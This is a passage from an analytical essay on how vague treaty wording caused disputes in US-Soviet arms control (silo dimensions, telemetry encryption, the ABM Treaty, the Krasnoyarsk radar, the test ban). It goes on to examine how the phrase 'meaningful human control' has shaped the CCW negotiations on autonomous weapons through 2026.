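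Congress had a less accurate picture. Kissinger told reporters that the American statement was a "safeguard". Koplow judges that officials' accounts were correct, but that many senators still came away believing the two sides had reached some understanding about the size of future missiles. Much of the anger over the SS-19 came from that belief.

The next treaty, SALT II, finally defined a heavy ICBM in 1979 as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM deployed by either side at signature (The American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). Throw-weight is roughly the load of warheads and related equipment that a missile can carry. The definition would have been circular if the parties had not also agreed that the SS-19 was the heaviest light ICBM. This agreement let the Soviet Union count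 the SS-19, which it had already built, as a light missile.

### Fifteen per cent of what?

While "heavy" remained undefined, silo size was the main agreed check on missile size. In 1972 the two delegations promised not to "significantly" increase the dimensions of their silos when modernising them. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, stated that this meant an increase of no more than "10-15 percent of the present dimensions", and his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, replied that this was also the Soviet understanding.

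They had replaced a vague word with a number, but hadn't specified what the number applied to. A silo is roughly a cylinder, and its volume is π*d*²*h*/4, where *d* is the diameter and *h* the depth. A given percentage therefore has very different effects depending on which dimension grows:

| What grows | Extra volume at 10% | Extra volume at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Depth only | 10% | 15% |
| Diameter only | 21% | 32% |
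| Both | 33% | 52% |

One government could argue that the limit allowed growth in only one dimension, while another could argue that it applied to each dimension separately. The wording also left open whether to measure the inside of the silo or its concrete shell. These questions began to matter in practice when the Soviet Union rebuilt silos for its larger missiles of the 1970s. Even on the strictest reading, the limit only loosely restricted missile size, because engineers can fit a larger missile into an unchanged silo by leaving less space around it.

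In SALT II the parties dropped the word "dimensions" and capped the increase at 32% of a silo's "original internal volume". Each side could divide the increase between diameter and depth as it chose, making a silo 32% deeper at the same diameter, for example, or about 10% bigger in both. The cap matches a 15% increase in diameter alone, since 1.15² is 1.3225. Measuring from the "original" volume also matters, because two successive 15% increases in diameter would add about 75% to the volume.

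### Encrypted test data

SALT II's definition of a heavy missile created a new problem because a satellite can photograph a silo, but the other side has to work out a missile's throw-weight, the load it carries, mainly from test flights. During a test, the missile radios measurements such as acceleration and fuel use back to its engineers. A foreign listening post can record these signals, which are called telemetry. Force equals mass times acceleration, so an analyst can use the missile's acceleration and an estimate of its engine's thrust to estimate its mass, and eventually its throw-weight. If the telemetry is encrypted, the analyst can't read the measurements.

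Article XV of SALT II prohibits "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". An attached understanding lets each side encrypt telemetry unless withholding the data impedes verification of compliance with the treaty. According to the copy of SALT II kept by FAS, an organisation of American scientists, President Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty's attachments too. The rule on encryption was therefore a joint commitment, unlike the American statement on heavy missiles.

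The two sides disagreed over the word "impedes". Soviet engineers encrypted much of their telemetry, and Soviet officials said the United States could still verify everything the treaty limited. American officials said they were losing data they needed. Whether encryption impeded verification depended on what American analysts could learn by other means, which the Soviets didn't know. When Soviet officials asked which measurements the Americans needed, the Americans declined to list them, because the list would have shown what their listening posts could and could not pick up.

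The argument became more serious with the SS-25, a missile the Soviet Union tested in the 1980s. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light ICBM, and a modified missile counted as new if its throw-weight, among other features, differed from the original's by more than 5%. The Soviet Union had already declared the SS-24 as its new type, so it described the SS-25 as a modernised version of the SS-13. American officials thought the difference was well over 5% and complained that encryption made it harder to measure.

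President Reagan called the encryption a violation in his first report to Congress on Soviet noncompliance, in January 1984. The status of the obligation was also awkward, because SALT II never entered into force. The report described the Soviet commitment as a legal obligation until 1981, while American ratification still seemed possible, and as a political commitment after that.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, took a simpler approach than SALT II. Each side had to broadcast all the telemetry from every flight test, then hand over recordings and the information needed to interpret them. With a small, fixed number of exceptions, the treaty banned encryption, jamming and the use of recoverable capsules to keep data off the air. A government that complained now only had to show that the signal was encrypted, whereas under SALT II it had to show that it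 had lost data it needed, which it could hardly do without revealing its intelligence methods.

The New START treaty of 2010 dropped the limit on throw-weight, the weight a missile can carry, so the two governments needed much less telemetry. They exchanged it for at most five launches a year.

### Lasers and the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty was based on the idea that neither side would dare to strike first if it couldn't stop the retaliation. It allowed each side a small defence at two fixed sites, and after 1974 at only one. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying missile defences that were mobile on land or based at sea, in the air or in space.

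The ABM Treaty's negotiators knew that lasers or particle beams might one day replace interceptor missiles. In Agreed Statement D, they provided for talks on specific limits if systems "based on other physical principles" appeared. They did not explicitly state that Article V also covered such systems. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars.

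This attracted little attention until March 1983, when President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defending the United States against missile attack. In October 1985 his administration adopted a new, broad reading of the treaty:

| Type of defence | Traditional, narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 technology, fixed on land | Allowed within the treaty's limits | The same |
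| 1972 technology, mobile or in space | No development, testing or deployment | The same |
| New physical principles, fixed on land | Testing allowed, deployment only by agreement | The same |
| New physical principles, mobile or in space | No development, testing or deployment | Testing allowed, deployment only by agreement |

The readings differed only on the last row, but that row included space-based lasers, which were among the main ideas behind SDI.

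Supporters of the broad reading relied on the words "currently consisting of" in the treaty's definition of an ABM system. If these words limit the definition to interceptors, launchers and radars, Article V does not apply to a laser, and only Agreed Statement D does. They added that the statement would have been unnecessary if the treaty already covered new technology. Defenders of the narrow reading answered that the phrase describes ABM systems as they were in 1972, and that the definition depends on what a system does. On this view, Agreed Statement D still has a purpose because Article V does not cover fixed land-based systems.

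The text alone leaves some room for argument, but the history favours the traditional, narrow reading. Koplow reports that most of the senior American negotiators denounced the new, broad reading. The only one to endorse it was Paul Nitze, who was also the only one serving in the Reagan administration. The Soviet Union rejected it too. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, defended it by noting that the Soviets had rarely said anything about the treaty's scope before SDI. One senator argued that they had resisted American attempts in 1972 to ban future systems. But Sofaer conceded that the traditional reading was "plausible", and a reading that one party adopts over the other's objection is only a unilateral statement.

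Senators also complained that they had approved the treaty in 1972 based on what officials told them about it. In March 1987 Sofaer testified that the Senate consents to the treaty as it was made, "irrespective of the explanations" it receives. Under that view, a treaty's meaning could depend on a secret negotiating record that senators had not seen when they voted. Sam Nunn, one of the leading senators who later gained access to that record, repeatedly said the new reading was historically wrong.

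The administration kept SDI within the narrow reading as a matter of policy but insisted that the law did not require this. In 1987 Congress refused to fund any SDI tests beyond a published list of tests that everyone involved agreed were compatible with the narrow reading. The following year the Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles on the condition that the government interpret it as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time of approval. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in July 1993.

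In the dispute over lasers, unlike the one over heavy missiles, there is little sign that the two governments knowingly left a disagreement unresolved in 1972. American officials developed the second reading thirteen years later, when it had become useful. The dispute is therefore a poor example of constructive ambiguity, but it shows how wording that seems clear enough when a treaty is signed can be reinterpreted later.

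A second gap in the ABM Treaty concerned defences against shorter-range missiles. Article VI barred both sides from giving air-defence or other missiles the ability to counter "strategic" ballistic missiles, and from testing them "in an ABM mode". The treaty did not specify how fast or far a missile had to travel to be strategic. Iraq's use of Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War increased American interest in defending troops and allies. The more capable planned systems might also have stopped some strategic missiles.

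In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements on which missile defences were acceptable. A defence with interceptors no faster than 3 km per second was acceptable if nobody tested it against targets that exceeded 5 km per second or a range of 3,500 km. For faster interceptors, which were more controversial, the parties agreed on the same limits for test targets but left the wording partly open by letting each government judge whether its own system complied.

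Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, had warned that a sharper distinction between the two kinds of defence could make verification more expensive, presumably because someone would have had to measure the speeds and ranges involved. This was never tested, because President Clinton did not send the agreements to the Senate and they did not enter into force. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, six months after giving notice, so that it could build a national missile defence.

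### A radar in the wrong place

The ABM Treaty also contained a much clearer rule, which the Soviet Union broke. Each country could build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar at the border that faces outward can warn of an attack, but one further inside the country might also track warheads passing overhead and guide interceptors towards them. Large radars of this kind take five to seven years to build, so American officials regarded them as the first visible sign of a forbidden national defence.

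In July 1983 American intelligence discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, put it more than 700 km from the nearest border. That border was to the south, but the radar faced north-east. The Soviet Union apparently chose the site for convenience. Podvig and Woolf consider the radar unsuitable for guiding interceptors and doubt it had much military significance.

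Even this rule left the Soviet Union some room to argue, and it offered a definition of "periphery" that would have included Krasnoyarsk. The treaty sets no maximum distance from the border, so "periphery" is vague, but a site 700 km inland is clearly outside it. The better defence was the claim that the radar tracked objects in space, because the treaty does not restrict radars built for that purpose. During the negotiations, the United States had asked for a right to approve other large radars, and then for advance notice of them, but the Soviets had refused both.

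The Soviet Union defended the radar as a space-tracking station, a claim that others could check. Three members of Congress visited the site in 1987. They largely agreed that the radar was a poor tool for missile defence, but they also questioned its value for tracking satellites. In talks with the Americans, Soviet representatives eventually had to concede that it would be badly suited to satellite tracking.

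The Soviet Union also accused the United States of breaking the same treaty by building new radars in Greenland and northern England, neither of which lies on the edge of American territory. The United States replied that it was modernising radars that the treaty had allowed it to keep. Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit, but it never cancelled out the American complaint.

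In September 1989, after six years of argument, Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly called it a "clear violation". The Soviet leadership wanted START, and American officials had said the Senate was unlikely to approve a new treaty while the radar stood.

Clear wording kept the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar focused, though it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building the radar or make it admit the breach quickly. Podvig and Woolf stress that both sides understood the complaint, even while they disagreed about whether the radar was a violation. The Soviet Union could truthfully defend the SS-19 by pointing out that it had never accepted the American definition, but to defend Krasnoyarsk it had to give a false account of what the radar was for.

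### What counts as a nuclear explosion?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. A definition would have had to state what remained legal, and the nuclear powers had at first wanted to exempt small tests but disagreed about how small. In August 1995 France and the United States supported a ban on tests of any yield, however small, and Britain, Russia and China later accepted one. A broad definition might also have covered laboratory experiments in which lasers trigger fusion in tiny fuel pellets.

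The "zero-yield" reading of the CTBT permits subcritical experiments, in which some atoms split, but bans tests that produce a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. In a chain reaction, each fission releases neutrons that can cause others. If 100 fissions cause 90 more, and those cause 81, the reaction is subcritical and dies out after about 1,000 fissions in total. If 100 fissions cause 110, and those cause 121, the reaction is supercritical and grows until the material blows itself apart. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), all five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT understand the ban in this way.

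The line between subcritical and supercritical experiments is clear in physics but hard to apply from outside a test site. A slightly supercritical experiment can release less energy than the conventional explosive that sets it off. Rival governments could settle whether an experiment had crossed the line only if both had access to on-site measurements, so even an explicit zero-yield rule would be imprecise in practice.

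In 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing the zero-yield standard, and the State Department expressed "concerns" about activity in China. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis". Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny.

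On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, made the accusation against China specific, telling a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). He said China had hidden its testing by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity to weaken the shock wave. According to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, another American official later said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a "probable explosion" of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nur, China's former test site.

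The public seismic evidence doesn't settle the matter. The CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring network, reported two very small events twelve seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below the level of about 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can identify explosions, so the CTBTO could not determine their cause with confidence. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a wave pattern that either an explosion or an earthquake could produce, and it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

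Decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity, would make a test even harder to identify. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which found that a cavity in rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. An explosion of 300 tonnes would then look like one of about 8 to 15 tonnes. The American allegation is therefore possible, but a weak signal, or none at all, can fit it almost as well as a strong one.

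China's denial also went further than the evidence. In remarks from 11 February published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), an ambassador said the monitoring organisation had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Six days later, the organisation disclosed the two small events, without saying that either was an explosion. The Arms Control Association noted in October that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations.

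The CTBT allows inspectors to visit a suspected test site, but only after the treaty enters into force. That requires ratification by 44 specific states, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have yet to ratify. In the meantime, the United States has tried other approaches. On 30 September 2026 it set off a conventional explosive underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (*US says it conducted experiment*, The Straits Times, 2026). A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to mutual visits.

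### Which quarrels could better wording have prevented?

The dispute over the silo limit would have been the easiest to prevent. The negotiators had already agreed on a number, and adding the word "volume" or "diameter" would have made clear what it applied to. The Soviet Union may have preferred the looser wording because it was about to rebuild its silos, but it accepted a limit on volume in 1979. The negotiators may have left the point open because they were rushed at the 1972 summit.

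The United States had proposed a better definition of a heavy missile, based on a figure of 70 cubic metres, but the Soviet Union rejected it. That definition would have prevented the argument over the SS-19 only if Moscow had been willing to give up or redesign a missile it was determined to build. Without Soviet agreement, negotiators could either leave the term undefined or have no limit on converting silos for heavy missiles. The Nixon administration could still have avoided some of the anger at home by telling Congress plainly that the agreement did not stop the SS-19.

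Adopting the START I rule on telemetry in 1979 would have prevented most of the quarrel over encryption, but the rule required far more openness than the Soviet Union accepted then. Listing the measurements each side needed would have been a smaller step, but it would have exposed American intelligence methods. The word "impedes" in SALT II at least gave the United States grounds for complaint, which it would not have had if the treaty had left encryption out.

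The ABM Treaty's negotiators could have added a sentence applying Article V to every technology. If both delegations understood the treaty this way, as most of the American negotiators later said, they should have found the sentence easy to accept. It would have blocked the broad reading, but Reagan would still have wanted to test space-based defences. His administration would have had to seek an amendment or give six months' notice of withdrawal, as the United States did in 2001. The dispute would have been more honest, though the treaty might have ended sooner.

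A definition of "explosion" would do little to resolve the current accusations under the test ban, because China denies having tested at all. It doesn't argue that the treaty permits small supercritical tests. The missing definition would matter if a government admitted to such a test and claimed that it was legal.

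## What has "meaningful human control" done in the weapons talks?

Many governments want autonomous weapons to be under "meaningful human control". Unlike "nuclear explosion", whose meaning the five nuclear powers agree on, the phrase has no agreed definition. An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that finds, chooses and attacks targets without further human help once switched on. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular types of weapon through separate protocols.

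No CCW protocol contains the phrase "meaningful human control", so no government has yet had to defend its conduct under it, as Israel has under "territories occupied". So far, the phrase has affected only the negotiations.

### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and the campaigners asked what kind of control it meant. They reasoned that almost everyone objects to a machine using force with no human control, but that a person who presses a button whenever a screen lights up, knowing nothing about the target, has control only in name. They therefore argued that the law should require enough human control to matter. They called this control "meaningful" without specifying what it involved, and invited governments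 to do so.

This suited the CCW's members, who agreed in late 2013 to start discussing the subject. Governments that wanted a ban, wanted rules or were just curious could all discuss human control.

The United States already had its own phrase. In November 2012 the Department of Defense had directed designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the talks, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

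The two phrases sound alike but set different requirements. "Meaningful" implies a minimum, though nobody has said where it lies, while "appropriate" implies a match with the circumstances, so the level required could sometimes be very low. "Control" suggests that a person can still affect what happens after launch, whereas a commander can exercise "judgment" before launch and have no further involvement.

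### How much, by whom and when?

The word "meaningful" leaves open how much control is enough. A person might need to know what the target is, have time to think and be able to refuse. If software proposes 180 targets an hour to one officer, the officer has 20 seconds to review each. Some governments would call this meaningful control and others a formality, and the phrase contains no numerical standard that either side could cite.

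The phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't specify which human must have control. The engineer who trained the target recognition software, the commander who approved the mission, the operator who launched the weapon and the soldier watching the video feed each control something different. Drafters in Geneva have had trouble with this too. According to *CCW Report*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, the chair of the talks replaced "user" with "operator" in the draft's description of the weapons. The same draft gives the duty to make legal assessments to a human within a chain of command, who may never touch the controls.

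"Control" is the hardest of the three, because a person can exercise it at several stages:

| Stage | What a person does | What the weapon then does alone |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Chooses and tests the target profile | Everything in the field |
| Activation | Sets the area, time and profile, and launches | Searches, chooses and attacks |
| Target selection | Confirms one particular target | Tracks and hits it |
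| Attack | Watches and can call it off | Steers |

People control even an anti-vehicle mine at the first two stages, when they set its trigger weight and choose the road. Article 36 originally asked for control over "individual attacks", which would seem to make control at the design stage alone insufficient. But an "attack" could mean one strike or an operation lasting an afternoon, so that phrase also needs a definition.

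Governments and their advisers have picked different stages for human control. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes two researchers at the British defence ministry's laboratory who want systems that require human input at specific steps of the targeting cycle. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, reports that several states at the March 2026 session pressed for binding language covering a weapon's entire life. The two positions are compatible, but careful laboratory testing and a well-drafted manual could satisfy the second unless it also specifies what must happen in the field.

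### How the drafts changed

A group of governmental experts has done most of the drafting. Since 2024 its task has been to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. Its drafts replaced the campaigners' phrase with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "control" with the American words "appropriate" and "judgment". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported that delegations were still debating what the new phrase meant in September 2025.

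The duty attached to the phrase also became weaker. A draft from November 2024, summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, would have prohibited states from using systems that operate without such control. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of 18 December, says that judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the weapons comply with international law, and that states "should" ensure it through a list of measures. A state that used a weapon without such control would have broken a prohibition under the first version, but under the second it could reply that the weapon complied with the law anyway.

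The draft's list of measures was more substantial than the phrase above it. Under it, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out alone. They should be able to deactivate the weapon in time or have it neutralise itself, and should not let it change its mission significantly without human involvement. The draft gave no figures, but a government could state most of these measures in precise terms, such as a number of hours or square kilometres.

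The experts met for the last time under that mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the 3 September session, shows how the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, handled disputed wording. He had removed a paragraph on manufacturing, which Austria regretted. Some delegations would not accept "shall" in that paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Removing the paragraph avoided the choice between the two words. He also said that "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous and had been replaced with "material", though that word is hardly more exact.

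France and Portugal reminded colleagues that they were not negotiating a treaty, and Portugal said this allowed more flexibility. Switzerland and Austria called the text a minimum. More deletions followed, and Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

In the final report, the phrase apparently became "control and human judgment", the words that both the chair and Türkiye's delegate used. The new order may only be stylistic, but read literally, "human" now describes the judgment and no longer the control.

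### What states said they had accepted

Before joining the consensus, Türkiye read a unilateral statement, which appears in the United Nations transcript of the final day. Türkiye said that references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, and did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It would read the word "must" in the report as describing only duties each state already had. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

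Russia was almost as clear a week later. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, records Russia's delegate calling human control an important element in complying with humanitarian law. He said that states should choose the specific forms and methods of control for themselves and that Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria had accepted the same report as Russia, but at this meeting it warned against a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", a fair description of what Russia was asking for.

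The report is more specific about which weapons it covers. The lawyer Aurel Sari quotes paragraph 25 in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It describes weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with fatal results, without intervention by a human operating the system. Earlier drafts had required the parts to be "functionally integrated". The chair dropped those words because delegations might understand them differently, and said the new wording meant the same thing. Sari doubts this. He thinks a distant sensor that merely feeds data into a network might now count as part of a weapon, and states might then have to review its legality.

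The chair also put on record how the description applies when personnel choose targets in advance. It excludes a system if they have picked out a specific target or group of targets, such as a particular formation, but includes a system that finds its own targets within a class they have specified.

### One munition under several readings

A loitering munition shows what these differences mean in practice. It is a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles until it finds a target. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, searches for enemy radars this way.

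Suppose an operator wants to destroy mobile missile launchers. She marks a 100-square-kilometre search area on a map, sets a two-hour search time, loads a profile of the launcher's shape and heat, and launches a munition. The munition compares each vehicle it detects with the profile and dives on the first match. Nobody confirms the target, and enemy jamming has cut the data link.

How much control she has depends partly on what else is in the box. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it contains 20 launchers and 2,000 civilian lorries, and that the munition recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes 0.5% of lorries for launchers. It would match 18 launchers and 10 lorries, so if it meets vehicles in random order, the first match has about a 36% chance of being a lorry. Now suppose she knows where the launchers are and draws a box of 10 square kilometres that contains all 20 of them but only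 200 lorries. With the same munition and the same actions at the console, the expected number of mistaken matches falls to one, and the chance that the first match is a lorry falls to about 5%.

| Reading | Is the munition allowed? |
|---|---|
| A person must approve each target | No, unless it sends back a picture and waits |
| A person must be able to stop each attack | Not while the link is jammed |
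| December 2025 draft | Probably in the small box, doubtfully in the large one |
| Red Cross proposal | Only against vehicles that are military by nature, and if its behaviour is predictable |
| American directive | Yes, if it passes review and commanders can exercise appropriate judgment |
| Russian position | Yes, if Russia considers its own form of control sufficient |

In a working paper submitted to the September session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature". A missile launcher qualifies, but a pickup truck that fighters are using for the day is a military objective only by use. A munition programmed to target pickups would therefore be illegal, even if every truck in the search area carried fighters.

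Under the September report, the munition counts as an autonomous weapon because the operator chose a profile and left it to find the vehicles. This classification doesn't prohibit it. If she had instead identified one column of launchers and sent the munition after only that column, it would seem to fall outside the description, based on the chair's explanation. But he also said that the description depends on what a system can do, and the same munition can fly both missions. The report doesn't clearly settle which statement prevails.

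### What could an inspector see?

Most of these readings depend on facts that leave few traces. An inspector in a depot could measure the munition, look for a data link and check for a self-destruct timer. A link would show that an operator can intervene, but not that one will. Whether the munition waits for approval may depend on a single software setting, which its owner could change after the inspector leaves. Someone watching the strike could not tell whether an operator had approved it, because the munition would dive the same way in either case.

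Wreckage is similarly limited as evidence. Ukraine's armed forces believe that Russia has used attack drones that act on their own as they approach a target. Digi.no's *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»* (2026) reports that Ukrainian experts examined the wreck of one that killed three people at a petrol station in July. Experts can often tell from the parts what a drone was able to do, but it is much harder to show that no person approved this particular attack.

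Mission records would be better evidence, since they could contain the box, the time limit, the profile and any approval. But the state that fired the weapon keeps those records and could alter them or refuse to hand them over. Türkiye's statement also rejected reading the September report as creating a duty to share source code or training data.

Some of the listed measures would be easier to verify than "meaningful human control". A munition can't search for longer than its fuel or battery lasts, so an inspector could estimate its maximum search time. A treaty that capped this time at one hour would give two hostile governments something to measure. The cap would also restrict weapons that some states want to keep, which may be one reason the drafts contain no numbers.

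### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The September report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Support for a treaty was wide by then. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of those five that is a member can block a decision.

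Before the conference, the United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that governments could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states wanted a finished draft protocol within a year. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported both proposals in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

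*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the wording through the last two days of the talks. Løvold plainly favours a treaty. His account of who objected to what is partly second-hand because the talks took place behind closed doors.

| Time | Wording under discussion | What it left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a binding "protocol" by 2028 | The content of the rules |
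| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as alternatives | Whether to negotiate at all, and whether the result would be a treaty |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", with new rules "where appropriate" | What a framework protocol is, and whether it would add any new rules |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | Which parts would bind |
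| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Whether any part would bind |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Whether it would bind, and whether it would prohibit or restrict anything |

During the night, only one draft contained a "presumption of a protocol". The phrase would have left the legal form open but put the burden on opponents to argue for something weaker, much as a presumption can decide an argument over missing words in a Security Council resolution.

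Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" because its delegation had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. The change of verb may matter less than Russia's objection suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a treaty. The change of noun matters more, because that committee knew it was writing a convention, whereas the weapons experts are writing an "instrument" whose nature the mandate expressly leaves open. According to 日本時事新聞, the experts must recommend a legal form for the text in their 2028 report, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

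The conference was precise about everything else. The experts will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, at an estimated cost of $348,700 a year. Supporters of a treaty got the 2028 deadline from their main proposal, and the United States got the number of meeting days it asked for. The new mandate goes further than the last one, under which the experts could only formulate elements.

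The mandate's wording fits two competing descriptions, as a well-made ambiguous clause would. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward and said it was for drafting an instrument "aimed at regulating" the weapons. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, presents this alongside a Swiss news report that describes the same decision as a minimal consensus. Løvold thinks Russia and the United States got what they wanted, a process they could veto.

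### Should anyone define it?

Those who want to leave human control undefined have two good arguments. The first is that weapons differ too much for one rule. A ship's defences may have only a few seconds to stop an incoming missile, and some anti-missile systems already work without a human decision for each shot. Requiring a person to approve every target could make such defences useless, while a definition loose enough to allow them might be far too permissive for weapons used in a crowded city. The second is that technology changes faster than treaties, so a rule about data links could be obsolete before enough states had ratified it.

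Humanitarian law already relies on terms of this kind. Commanders may not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage, and no treaty gives a formula for deciding what is excessive. Armed forces apply the rule through training, legal advice and past cases. "Meaningful human control" could gain a clearer meaning in the same way, especially if governments worked through examples together. The *Field manual* (2026) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, collects realistic land, sea and air scenarios for this purpose.

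The comparison has a weakness, because commanders apply "excessive" to deaths and military gains, which they already try to estimate, while "meaningful" has no such quantities attached to it. Governments have also had much longer to develop practice under the older rule, and they still disagree about it in most wars.

States that want to rely on existing law alone object to the phrase for a different reason. They say it adds nothing if it merely restates the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive harm and take precautions, and that if it means something more, nobody has told them what they would be agreeing to. They also argue that the law applies to what an attack does, whether a person or a machine aims it, and that an accurate machine may kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier. The United States argued in its November paper that autonomous functions can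 reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

This is a convincing objection to putting the bare phrase in a treaty, but not to limits on area, duration or type of target, which have a clear meaning. A state that dislikes an undefined standard should in principle prefer such limits. But in November Russia reportedly refused even the words "prohibitions and restrictions", with no specific restriction attached, so vagueness was evidently not its main objection. Supporters of a treaty also answer that existing law leaves each government to judge its own weapons in secret, and that after an attack goes wrong, it may be impossible to say which person was responsible.

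### A coalition without a limit

The strongest evidence in the phrase's favour is the number of governments that now want binding rules. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), the campaign coalition to which Article 36 belonged, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. By the middle of the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number supporting a treaty at 98. The counts measure slightly different things, and drones in Ukraine and elsewhere have surely persuaded more governments than any phrase did. But the phrase gave governments something to ask for before they agreed on details, and much of the experts' list of measures came from asking what control would require.

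Some of that list survived in the September report, which tells states to keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit targets, time and area suitably, and be able to stop the weapons where feasible. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from the final session, praised the draft's emphasis on the human role. A future treaty could replace "suitably" with numerical limits.

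But thirteen years after Article 36 introduced the phrase, the talks have not taken any weapon out of service or stopped a state from building one. The Red Cross observed that the experts had failed to agree on the content of prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not reach the final text. Russia can say that it supports human control, and Türkiye can join a consensus on it, without changing their arsenals. The open wording makes such claims respectable, which is a drawback for campaigners who hoped the phrase would embarrass governments into accepting limits.

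A clearer phrase probably would not have done better in the same forum. Under the consensus rule, Russia or the United States could have blocked a precise ban as easily as they blocked "negotiate". CCW members did agree to a clear ban in 1995, when they prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them in war. But few armed forces depended on blinding lasers, while many now want autonomous drones. The 98 states could write a treaty elsewhere by majority vote, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty would bind only the states that joined, and they would first have to agree on whether the munition in the box is legal.

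## When does a vague term turn into a dispute, and can it be repaired?

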